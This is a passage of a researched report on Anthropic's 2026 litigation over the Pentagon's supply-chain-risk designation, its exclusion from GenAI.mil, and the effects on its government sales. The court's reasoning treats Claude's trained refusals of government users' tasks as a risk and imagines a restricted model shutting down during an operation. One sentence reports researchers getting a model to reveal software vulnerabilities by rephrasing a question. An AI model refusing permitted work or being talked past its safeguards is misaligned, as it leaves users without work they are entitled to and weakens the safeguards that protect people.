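Lin had already blocked the same measures while the case went on. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), issued on 26 March in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, barred the government from enforcing the two directives and the Section 3252 designation. She required Anthropic to post a bond of only $100 and wrote that the department could still switch to other AI suppliers. In March, she had to decide only whether Anthropic was likely to win. By the July hearing, she thought the evidence was largely the same and that the government's position had, if anything, weakened.

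She delayed the March injunction by seven days so the government could seek emergency help from the Ninth Circuit. Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported that the government appealed on the last of those days, 2 April. The government did not ask for an emergency stay, so the injunction took effect.

Three weeks later, the government asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled on the Section 4713 designation. The government said the ruling might narrow the issues or even "obviate the need for this Court's review altogether", according to MLex (2026). The Ninth Circuit agreed and told the government to file a motion on next steps within 21 days of the end of the D.C. Circuit case.

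That case may not be over. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic on 25 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as open in November. The Ninth Circuit appeal was also open in October.

But that appeal concerns only the March injunction. Appeals courts usually treat such an appeal as moot once the trial court has issued a final judgment, so the government would need a separate appeal to overturn the August ruling. It normally has 60 days to file one, which made the deadline 26 October. Wilczynski and colleagues mention no such appeal, but they last updated their account a week before the deadline, so it is unclear whether the government filed one in time. If it didn't, the August judgment is probably final,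 but the Section 4713 designation would still stand.

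## Can refusing contract terms make a supplier a security risk? The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Lin could not review the Section 4713 designation because Congress gave only the D.C. Circuit the power to do so. Hegseth had signed that designation and the one Lin ruled on the same day, 3 March, and Michael's memo supplied the reasons for both. The D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September, four weeks after Lin, and two of its three judges sided with the department.

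### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets any agency head ban contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, the agency head must first conclude in writing that the ban is necessary to reduce a supply-chain risk and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency head must also warn the supplier and let it respond. The warning can come after the ban if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, and Hegseth used this exception.

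Section 3252 is older. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service got malware into the department's classified networks on a USB drive, according to Lawfare. The two definitions share much of their wording, but not all of it:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
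| What they might do it to | a national security system | information-technology products more generally |
| What might result | spying, denial, disruption or anything else that would "degrade" the system | spying, denial, disruption or anything else that would "manipulate" the product |

Because Section 4713 covers "any person," the government doesn't have to show that the supplier is an enemy. The change from "subvert" to "manipulate" matters even more, because subverting a system means undermining it, but people can manipulate things for good reasons too. The product doesn't have to work worse as a result, either. The addition of "extract data" matters less here because the department complained about refusals and hidden changes, not stolen information.

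Both lists still begin with hostile acts, so the case depended on whether "otherwise manipulate" covers only other hostile acts or almost any way of controlling what a product does.

### The April refusal to suspend the designation

On 11 March, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation while its case (No. 26-1049) was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also pointed out that Hegseth was barring contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months.

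Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April to halt the supply-chain risk label for now. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that a later victory could not repair, according to Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", evidently the war with Iran. They concluded that the balance "cuts in favor of the government", as quoted by MeriTalk.

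This comparison somewhat exaggerates what Anthropic was asking for. A suspension would not have made the department buy Claude, but it would have let contractors keep building Claude into products for the military in wartime, against the secretary's wishes.

The judges had decided by weighing harms, so Anthropic could still win on the law. They also granted its fallback request for a faster schedule.

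### The May argument and a second petition

At the argument on 19 May, Katsas and Rao focused on how hard AI is to predict. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said, according to Bloomberg, and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Henderson called the department's actions "spectacular overreach". Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, reported that the judges otherwise questioned both sides about equally hard and that courts had barely tested the statute.

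Meanwhile, the department was still dealing with Anthropic's objections. Anthropic had replied to the supporting material it received on 19 March, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. Anthropic soon had a second petition before the court, No. 26-1162, which appears to challenge that refusal. The judges joined the two cases on 24 June and asked for more briefs, though Henderson would not have requested them. The majority later relied on Hegseth's refusal when it excused the lack of an earlier warning.

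### How Katsas read "manipulate"

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. He gave "manipulate" its dictionary meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and read "deny" as declining to grant or allow something. These definitions appear in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), one of the four trade groups that backed Anthropic in court.

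Given those meanings, the argument is that Anthropic is a "person" that controls its product's design and operation, because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. When Claude refuses a task, it denies the user a function. Bot Mutiny reports that Katsas saw no reason to doubt that the company had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

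Anthropic had argued that it has no back door or remote kill switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He also quoted Amodei's description of this training as giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". No one can list in advance every request that a model with values will refuse, so the description supported the department's claim that it couldn't be sure what Claude would do.

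### "Ample support" in the record

The majority relied on Claude's built-in restrictions, its refusal to do some tasks for government users, and the dispute over the overseas military operation. Lin had considered much of the same evidence and ruled the other way.

The two courts were looking for different things. Claude's refusals at a public health agency are poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a weapon, but they do show that Claude's training sometimes stops it from doing what a government user wants, which Katsas considered a form of manipulation. Because he defined the word so broadly, the department needed little evidence. He also thought that judges owe the government more deference when its decision involves assessing national security.

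The evidence still does not match the reason for the designation. Hegseth acted because Anthropic would not change its contract, but the refusals came from Claude's training, which signing an "any lawful use" clause would not have changed. The dispute over the overseas operation comes closest to connecting the evidence to that reason, because the majority thought it had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. But it is also the weakest of the three facts, since Michael himself had written that the contract clearly allowed that use.

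### The late warning

Anthropic argued that Hegseth had no urgent reason to skip the warning. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because an earlier chance to respond would not have helped. Anthropic had received the department's material in March and made its case, and Hegseth had not changed his mind.

Hegseth's refusal in June, after Anthropic had replied, counts against Lin's view that a warning could have made a difference. But Hegseth had publicly called his decision final in February and had spent three months defending it in court, so he was less likely to change course than an official who had not yet decided.

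The majority rejected the constitutional due process claim for a related reason. It held that the need to move quickly allowed the department to exclude Anthropic first and hear from it afterwards. Lin had found no such urgency.

### Contract or speech?

Katsas agreed with Anthropic on two of the three things it had to prove for its free-speech claim: that the First Amendment protects its advocacy on AI safety, and that exclusion from the department's supply chain is a serious penalty. But he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion.

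His main evidence was the timeline, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and wanted to do more business with it. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published his long essay in January 2026. They acted only after Anthropic rejected the "all lawful uses" term.

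Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the government has acted lawfully. He also thought the post of 27 February was mostly about the contract, because Hegseth had called Anthropic's behaviour a "textbook case" of how not to do business with the Pentagon.

The timeline is good evidence against the claim that Hegseth was punishing years of advocacy, and it fits his private ultimatum of 24 February. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that Anthropic suffered for defending its refusal in public, because Michael's memo listed the company's public statements among the reasons the risk had grown. If those statements influenced the designation, the contract was not the only reason for it.

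The majority's account is also hard to reconcile with what the government's lawyers told Lin, that better contract terms would not have solved the problem. Both can be true only if Hegseth acted on Anthropic's refusal while his department believed that accepting the terms would not have removed the danger.

Katsas ended by acknowledging risks on both sides. An overly restricted model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail, and an unrestricted one might invent a target for a lethal strike. "In our Republic," he wrote, the president and the secretary of war must balance those risks, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026). This is close to the department's argument about accountability. But Anthropic disputed whether Congress had allowed the secretary to use this law to enforce his choice of model, and had never denied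 that the department could choose another one.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not decide the speech question. She agreed with her colleagues that the statutory question depended on the words "or otherwise manipulate", and she accepted that the wording allowed both readings. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, one manipulates a doorknob by turning it or a gas pedal by pressing it.

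Henderson thought the surrounding words ruled out that reading. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list of specific examples to cover only things of the same sort. Here the list includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so she read "manipulate" to mean "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She concluded that Congress did not intend the law for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

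She thought the law's history supported her position, because Congress had passed it in response to warnings from US intelligence agencies about hostile actors.

She also objected that the majority's reading makes the word "risk" almost meaningless. Under that reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits on its product would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating it. The word "maliciously" would also have little meaning, because if any control over a product counts as manipulation, Congress had no need to single out people who add unwanted functions with malice.

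The Clearinghouse summary of the case misreports Henderson as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition. She concluded the opposite, and would have had no reason to dissent if she had held the view described in the summary.

### Could the department exclude any supplier over its terms?

Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk receiving the same label. CCIA likewise argues, on behalf of the technology industry, that the court turned a protection against foreign cyber-espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers. It thinks the majority confused open licensing terms with hostile acts. CCIA's members want to control the terms on which they sell technology, but the concern follows fairly directly from the majority's reasoning. By Katsas's definition, OpenAI also manipulates the models it supplies, because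 it builds safeguards into them.

Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling may also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department, even though the majority held that Anthropic's speech had nothing to do with its exclusion.

The best defence of the ruling starts with the statute's wording. In 2018, Congress already had a definition that required an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, but it chose "any person" and "manipulate" instead. Courts normally assume such changes are deliberate. A law meant to keep military systems working could also sensibly ignore motive, because a soldier whose software won't carry out a command is in the same danger whether its maker acted from malice or conscience.

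The ruling is also somewhat narrower than its critics suggest, because it applies only to suppliers that can build their limits into the product. A company that sells trucks and forbids certain uses in the contract can't make the truck stop, so it doesn't manipulate the truck even on the majority's reading. This protects many traditional contractors but few software companies, since most can build limits into their products. Software companies still have some protection, because the law requires the secretary to find the exclusion necessary and consider milder measures. But the majority readily accepted his wish for a "clean break" with Anthropic, so a future supplier probably shouldn't count on those conditions.

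In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) offers the simpler defence that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That justifies dropping Anthropic as a supplier, but the clean-break argument is also needed to justify banning contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

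### How both rulings can stand

Lin held that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk, while the D.C. Circuit let the department treat it as one. Both rulings can stand legally because Lin applied Section 3252, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that narrower definition. Neither court had to follow the other, because Lin sits in a different circuit and district court rulings don't bind the D.C. Circuit.

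Lin and the D.C. Circuit also reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed the February directives, which applied to every federal agency and to contractors' unrelated business. The D.C. Circuit considered only Anthropic's exclusion from one department's supply chain, which is easier to explain as a contract dispute than the broader directives, which look more like punishment. The D.C. Circuit also had a different record, because it could count the reconsideration that ended in June as part of the Section 4713 process.

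These differences don't fully explain the disagreement about speech. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day after the same quarrel. Lin found that he did so partly to punish Anthropic for its public statements, while Katsas found that he did so because of the contract. It would be odd if he had different motives for the two letters. A higher court may have to decide which account is right, and Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both rulings could face years of appeals.

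### What the designation bars today

The Section 4713 designation remains in force. The department cannot award Anthropic contracts that the designation covers unless Hegseth changes or withdraws it. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department, either by hiring Anthropic as a subcontractor or by building its models into what they deliver.

The designation doesn't bind civilian agencies or stop defence contractors from using Claude for their other customers or for business unrelated to the department. The February directives would have restricted both groups, but Lin's order prevents the government from enforcing them. Her order also cancelled the Section 3252 designation, though this changes little for Anthropic's defence work while the broader exclusion remains.

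### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit on 13 October, asking the same three judges or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the warning Congress required, and that the majority's decision conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and with Lin's ruling.

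Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the petition with legislative history, meaning the hearings, reports and speeches that accompany a bill. He argues that these records point to different threats from the ones the majority identified using a dictionary. This history helps Anthropic only if the judges will consider it. Many judges now give such material little weight, although Frazier notes that Supreme Court justices with different outlooks have recently looked beyond a statute's text.

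A majority of the court's active judges would have to vote for a full rehearing, and appeals courts grant very few. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, nonetheless thinks the court will probably grant one. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed earlier rulings that favored the executive branch. These cases show that the court is willing to step in, but they are too few to give reliable odds. Anthropic's case has features that tend to attract a rehearing, including a divided panel and a little-tested law that affects many companies.

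A vote to rehear the case would normally set aside the panel's judgment but would not suspend the designation. Anthropic would still have to win the rehearing or persuade the judges to grant the pause they refused in April. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December.

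## What kept Claude off GenAI.mil on 31 August

Claude was not on GenAI.mil on 31 August because Anthropic and the department had never agreed on a contract for the site. By then, the Section 4713 designation also stopped them from signing one. Either alone would have kept Claude off, but the missing contract came first and led to the designation.

The lawsuits did not cause Claude's absence, though they featured in much of the September coverage. Anthropic sued on 9 March, after the talks had failed and the government had imposed its ban. Without the California case, Claude would have faced more barriers in August, because the February directives and the Section 3252 designation would still have been in force.

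The two lawsuits didn't stop the government from dealing with Anthropic, although a lawsuit can make officials less willing to compromise. On 17 April, less than six weeks after Anthropic sued, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the Mythos model, according to Lin's August order. News reports from about that time said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun to deploy Mythos.

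### No contract both sides would sign

OpenAI and xAI reached agreements with the department, and their models were eventually added to the site. Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause, and Claude was never added. If the government had ended its dealings with Anthropic on 27 February without issuing a directive or a designation, GenAI.mil would probably have had the same three models in August.

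The main reason for doubt is Michael's "very close" email of 4 March, sent hours before the designation letters arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's formal notice appeared to end further negotiation, so the designation may have prevented a deal. But the talks had already collapsed on 27 February over the analysis of bulk data on Americans, and it is unclear whether the two sides had settled that issue by 4 March.

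Even a last-minute deal on 27 February might have come too late for the 31 August launch. ChatGPT took 203 days from agreement to launch. At that pace, Claude would have reached the site on 18 September, or in early November at Grok's pace. Claude might have launched sooner because it already had the necessary security approval.

### The designation and the removal order

The Section 4713 designation was still in force on 31 August, and the D.C. Circuit did not rule until more than three weeks later. The designation also covers subcontracts, so Anthropic's partner companies could not have brought Claude to GenAI.mil on its behalf.

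Even if Anthropic had accepted the clause over the summer, Hegseth would have had to change or withdraw the designation before the department could sign. He would probably have done so, because in February he had presented the clause as the way to avoid a designation. But if the D.C. Circuit had struck down the designation in August, Anthropic and the department would still have had no contract.

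The removal order made less difference, since cancelling it would not have put Claude on the site. Claude had never run on GenAI.mil, so there was nothing to remove, although adding it would have contradicted an order to take it out of every other system. The order's legal basis had also weakened on 27 August, when Lin ruled that the department acted unlawfully in relying on Hegseth's directive and the Section 3252 designation to order an end to the use of Anthropic's products. But the department could still rely on the Section 4713 designation, and it could stop using a product it no longer wanted.

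### Security approval and the choice of supplier

Security approval was probably not an obstacle. Claude had held the required IL5 approval since June 2025, and Lin described the approval without mentioning any withdrawal. If the department later withdrew it, the ban is the most likely reason, since officials never reported a security fault in Claude.

Lin's ruling did not affect the launch because it left the department free to choose its suppliers, as long as it acted lawfully. Leaving Claude out purely because Amodei had criticised the department could be unlawful, since the First Amendment can apply when the government refuses to award a contract. But the department could answer that Anthropic had refused a term the department wanted from every supplier.

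### The deadlines around the launch

The launch came close to several dates by which the department was supposed to have stopped using Claude:

| Source of the deadline | Counted from | Time allowed | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| February directives | 27 February | six months | 27 August, the day of Lin's ruling |
| Removal order | 5 or 6 March | 180 days | 1 or 2 September |
| Michael's later target | – | – | end of September |

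Both new models were already overdue, and Lin issued her ruling once she had finished it, regardless of when the department wanted it. The dates are therefore not proof that the department timed the launch to replace Claude just as Claude's time ran out.

The department meant to replace Claude. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said in March that his staff were working to install other models, though it would take more than a month to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Stanley's office also has the task force that trains staff to use GenAI.mil, so the replacement work may have overlapped with the work on GenAI.mil. But this is not evidence that anyone picked 31 August because of the deadlines.

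The department missed the first two deadlines. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Lin's ruling had therefore not changed his timetable, a question eWeek had left open. It is unclear whether his figure referred to systems, users or tasks.

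It is less certain whether the department met the September target. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television on 11 October that the Pentagon had "already" replaced Anthropic's models, with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). But Michael had said that Palantir's share of the work moved months earlier, and Sankar may have been describing only that share, not the last 10%. The department does not seem to have announced that it finished.

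### Why three suppliers and not four

In September, Michael expanded on the department's argument against "vendor lock". Vincent reported that he said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, whether or not it had a dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind. Michael added that the leading developer changes every month, and maybe every week.

This is a good argument against the way the department had used Claude in its classified systems. But it also counts against leaving a leading developer off GenAI.mil, because if the best model changes every month, in some months it may be Claude.

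The department could reply that suppliers' terms matter as well as their number. Staff build projects and habits around a model, and they have to move that work to another one if the supplier forbids a use that later becomes important. With three suppliers that accept its terms, the department can already drop any one of them. A fourth would add less protection and would need its own secure environment and testing. A supplier that has refused the department's terms also makes a poor backup, because it might refuse again in an emergency.

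That reply is stronger for military operations than for the office work people do on GenAI.mil. The department also gives up whatever Claude does better than the other models, though it's hard to tell how much that is.

Michael said that people using Maven, Palantir's military software that had included Claude, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He gave no test results, and he had an obvious interest in praising the replacements. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. But the official blamed features missing from the government systems, such as the ability to build agents or use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox, so the comparison isn't good evidence that Claude is the better model.

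### Did Anthropic choose to stay out?

One reading is that Anthropic chose to be left out. It knew the deadline and the threatened penalties when it refused the clause. Scientific American described the company as willing to risk being forced out of the government rather than compromise on safety. Anthropic testified that giving up the limits it considered essential "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Amodei's offers to help with a changeover also suggest he had accepted that Anthropic might lose the work.

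The other reading is that the department shut Anthropic out by changing its requirements after using Claude Gov under the same two restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of its other limits and kept talking after the ban. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Amodei describing "productive conversations" about whether the Pentagon could keep using Claude. According to Scientific American, Amodei was reportedly trying to revive the talks while Michael said on X that they were over.

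OpenAI's experience gives the second reading some support. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the department's demand in an agreement covering the department's classified networks, then hastily added the kind of surveillance limits Anthropic had wanted. If the department could accept those limits, "all lawful uses" was a less rigid condition than Hegseth had suggested. But the two companies' wording may differ in important ways, and the agreement did not cover GenAI.mil.

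Anthropic chose to go without a contract, knowing what the department required. That choice explains more about Claude's absence on 31 August than the designation does, because Claude would probably have been missing even without the designation. Anthropic did not choose the designation, which went well beyond a customer's decision to buy elsewhere and explains more about the company's position since then. Accepting the clause would no longer be enough to get Claude onto the site, because Hegseth would also have to lift the designation or a court would have to overturn it.

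### Claude's status since the launch

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios on 2 September, "We trust Anthropic", and said the company was "back on the right side". Michael replied on X the next day that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). Lutnick does not choose the Pentagon's suppliers, so his comments had little practical effect there.

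Curi also reported that Anthropic had given Tom Brown, a co-founder, a larger role in its dealings with the White House, after personality differences under Amodei had worsened the conflict. If this has improved relations with the White House, it does not seem to have done so with the Pentagon. In October, Sankar listed the models the department was using as those of xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which users can download and run themselves.

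As of early December, neither the department nor Anthropic appears to have announced new talks about GenAI.mil, and Claude is still not on the site as far as public reports show.

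## What the dispute has done to Anthropic's government business

When the talks failed, Anthropic lost a place on GenAI.mil. The department also cancelled its existing contracts with the company and gave Claude's classified work to competitors. Anthropic lost less business elsewhere in the government and recovered some of it. The government's main purchasing agency brought Claude back in April, and parts of the government began using Anthropic's new Mythos model within weeks of the designation.

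### The department's own contracts

In July 2025, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department. Neither side seems to have published how much the department spent. About eight months of the agreement had passed when Hegseth signed the designations. If the department had spent evenly toward the $200 million limit, about $130 million would have been left. Anthropic's loss could be smaller if the department never meant to spend the full amount, or larger if it had ordered little by then.

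Anthropic also lost its position on the classified systems, where Claude had been the only model. Units there usually accessed Claude through Palantir, so this business was largely separate from the $200 million agreement.

On 1 May 2026, the department signed agreements to put other companies' AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source AI. The department said it would deploy their products for "lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Anthropic had refused. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX make models that compete directly with Claude, while Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are better known for cloud computing and chips.

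Anthropic would probably have lost its monopoly on the department's classified networks anyway, since the department was already negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI over classified work in February, before the ban. Without the dispute, though, Claude could have stayed on those networks as one of several models.

Replacing Claude took longer than Hegseth's public statements suggested. On 14 June, he wrote that the department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building" three months earlier. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the department announced a day later that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, so as much as a third may still have depended on Claude. By September, Michael put the share of classified work moved at about 90%. The two figures may not be comparable, since the June announcement covered AI workflows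 in general.

It is hard to tell how well the replacements do Claude's old work. The department presumably tested them much as it tests each new Claude model, but it does not seem to have published any results. Officials' remarks were unfavourable to Grok early in the year and favourable to both replacements by September, but they are a poor substitute for test results.

### Do early places on GenAI.mil build lasting habits?

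Missing the launch might also cost Anthropic future sales, because people tend to keep using tools they know. Someone who has set up projects in ChatGPT or playbooks in Grok would have to rebuild them to switch to Claude. Officials who help choose the department's next AI products may also favour the one they use every day. More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil by 1 May, when it offered only Gemini, so Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all missed the site's fastest growth.

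There is little evidence on how long such habits last. The department's count of users doesn't show whether they stick with one model. Gemini was the only model on the site for almost nine months. The number of its users who switched to ChatGPT or Grok after 31 August would be useful evidence, but the department does not appear to have released it.

Claude's history on the classified systems suggests that users' habits give a supplier only limited protection against being replaced. Claude was the only leading model available to staff there, yet the department moved most of the work off it in a little over six months. Hegseth ordered the move, so it doesn't show that users wanted to leave. But its speed suggests that the department's leaders could also bring Claude back quickly if they changed their minds.

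The designation is a much bigger obstacle than habit, because it keeps Anthropic from competing for the site's users at all.

### What defence contractors may still do with Claude

In March, government lawyers told the California court that the ban on contractors was much narrower than Hegseth's post of 27 February suggested. The law firm Wiley summarised their position in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). They said contractors could keep using Claude for commercial customers and other federal agencies, because the Section 3252 designation applied only when Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on specific work for the department. A contractor's programmers could even use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a department national security system. The department might still forbid that, but only by using some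 other power.

These assurances concerned the designation that Judge Lin later cancelled. The surviving designation, under Section 4713, is broader. It covers the department's purchases of information technology generally, including products in which the technology is only incidental, according to *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a spring briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. The firm says the department enforces Section 4713 mainly through a standard contract clause, which forbids contractors to use a banned supplier's products "as part of the performance" of a contract, even if they never deliver those products to the government.

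On a strict reading, that could include using Claude to write code that ends up in a military system, a use the government's lawyers had said Section 3252 allowed. A contractor bound by the clause must make a reasonable search for any such use. If it finds one, it has three business days to tell the contracting officer and ten to submit a plan to address it. The department can also deny a company future contracts because it relies on a banned supplier.

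In the spring, it was unclear whether these duties applied to Claude. Wiley noted that the government had not issued an exclusion order against Anthropic under the 2018 law behind Section 4713. A cautious contractor would still have had good reason to check where its staff were using Claude, since reporting a use that turned out to be allowed would do less harm than hiding a prohibited one.

The D.C. Circuit's September ruling gave contractors more reason to be cautious about using Claude. Lawyers at Blank Rome then advised them to consider, among other steps, whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation doesn't require that, but a company that does both military and civilian work has to keep Claude out of the military part and be able to prove it. If the same programmers work on both,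 it may be cheaper to give everyone a different model.

### Did firms drop Claude when they didn't have to?

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that, before the March injunction, contractors were reassessing their reliance on Anthropic and in many cases looking to end it. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the government's measures, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Investors raised similar concerns.

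Many of these customers probably faced little legal risk. Amodei wrote on 5 March that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers, because it applied only to using Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Anthropic did not tell the court how many of the hundred customers who inquired stopped buying. It had an interest in stressing their alarm because it was asking for an injunction, but the government did not contest its account.

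Trade associations reported more definite losses. They told the court that the government's measures had led companies to terminate contracts and freeze partnerships, and that some needed to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The associations did not separate the firms that had to drop Claude from those that did so out of caution. That distinction was hard to draw in early March because Hegseth's post had told every military contractor to drop Claude.

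Evidence from after the September ruling would be more useful, because contractors knew by then that the wider ban was gone. The Blank Rome advice shows that lawyers thought a complete exit was worth considering, but it doesn't show how many clients chose one.

### Civilian agencies

Trump's directive had its quickest effect outside the military. Lin's August order gives the dates on which several agencies acted:

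| Agency | Date in 2026 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration (GSA) | 27 February | Suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies |
| Office of Personnel Management | 27 February | Blocked access to Claude |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 28 February | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model |
| Treasury | 2 March | Announced the end of all use; the models were gone by the end of the week |
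| Veterans Affairs | 3 March | Suspended access until it received further guidance |
| Commerce | early March | Removed Anthropic's products from the systems of several offices |

The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, Health and Human Services said it would disable Claude, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove it from view. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that looks after nuclear weapons, went beyond blocking its own staff by telling its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI and sending the company stop-work orders.

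Lin's injunction took effect on 2 April. The next day, GSA restored Anthropic's models to GSA Chat, its internal chatbot, and to services for outside users, and allowed other systems to connect to them. It also put the models back on its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers with pre-negotiated terms. Other agencies buy from that catalogue, so this reopened more of the market than if a single agency had resumed using Claude.

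It is less clear how many of the other agencies turned Claude back on. The injunction stopped them from enforcing the directive, but they could still choose another model for ordinary reasons, such as price or convenience. NASA had ended at least some access to Anthropic's services around the end of February, but according to news reports from April, it was deploying Mythos.

Some of the business did not return quickly. A partner company with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The FDA is part of Health and Human Services, which had announced that it was disabling Claude, so the partner was probably following its customer. Lin still listed this among Anthropic's losses in August. Even after an agency lifts a ban, a contractor that has rebuilt its product around another model has to pay to switch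 back.

### Intelligence and cybersecurity

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme for using its new Mythos model in defensive cybersecurity. The next day, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. The government was defending its claim that Anthropic endangered military systems while its officials considered how Mythos could protect other systems.

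Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos, and it later gave government partners access. According to news reports that Lin cited, the White House's budget office began preparing procedures for agencies to adopt the model, and the National Security Agency (NSA) started deploying it.

The NSA's use of Mythos is the hardest to reconcile with the ban, because the agency is part of the Department of War and the removal order covers all the department's systems. The department may have made an exception. Martin reported that Michael told CNBC on 1 May that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, but called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Michael did not explain why the department's distrust of Anthropic's other models shouldn't apply to Mythos. One possible practical reason is that a model that can find software weaknesses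 is useful for defence even if its maker is difficult to deal with.

In June, Commerce Department export restrictions led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), carrying a Reuters report. Roytburg cites media accounts that Amazon researchers had got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had reported this to the White House. If those accounts are right, Commerce acted because of the models' skill with software flaws, which also made Mythos attractive to security agencies. The episode was unrelated to GenAI.mil or the two restrictions in the Pentagon dispute.

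The government's interest survived it. When Lin ruled on 27 August, officials were still discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos in sensitive settings.

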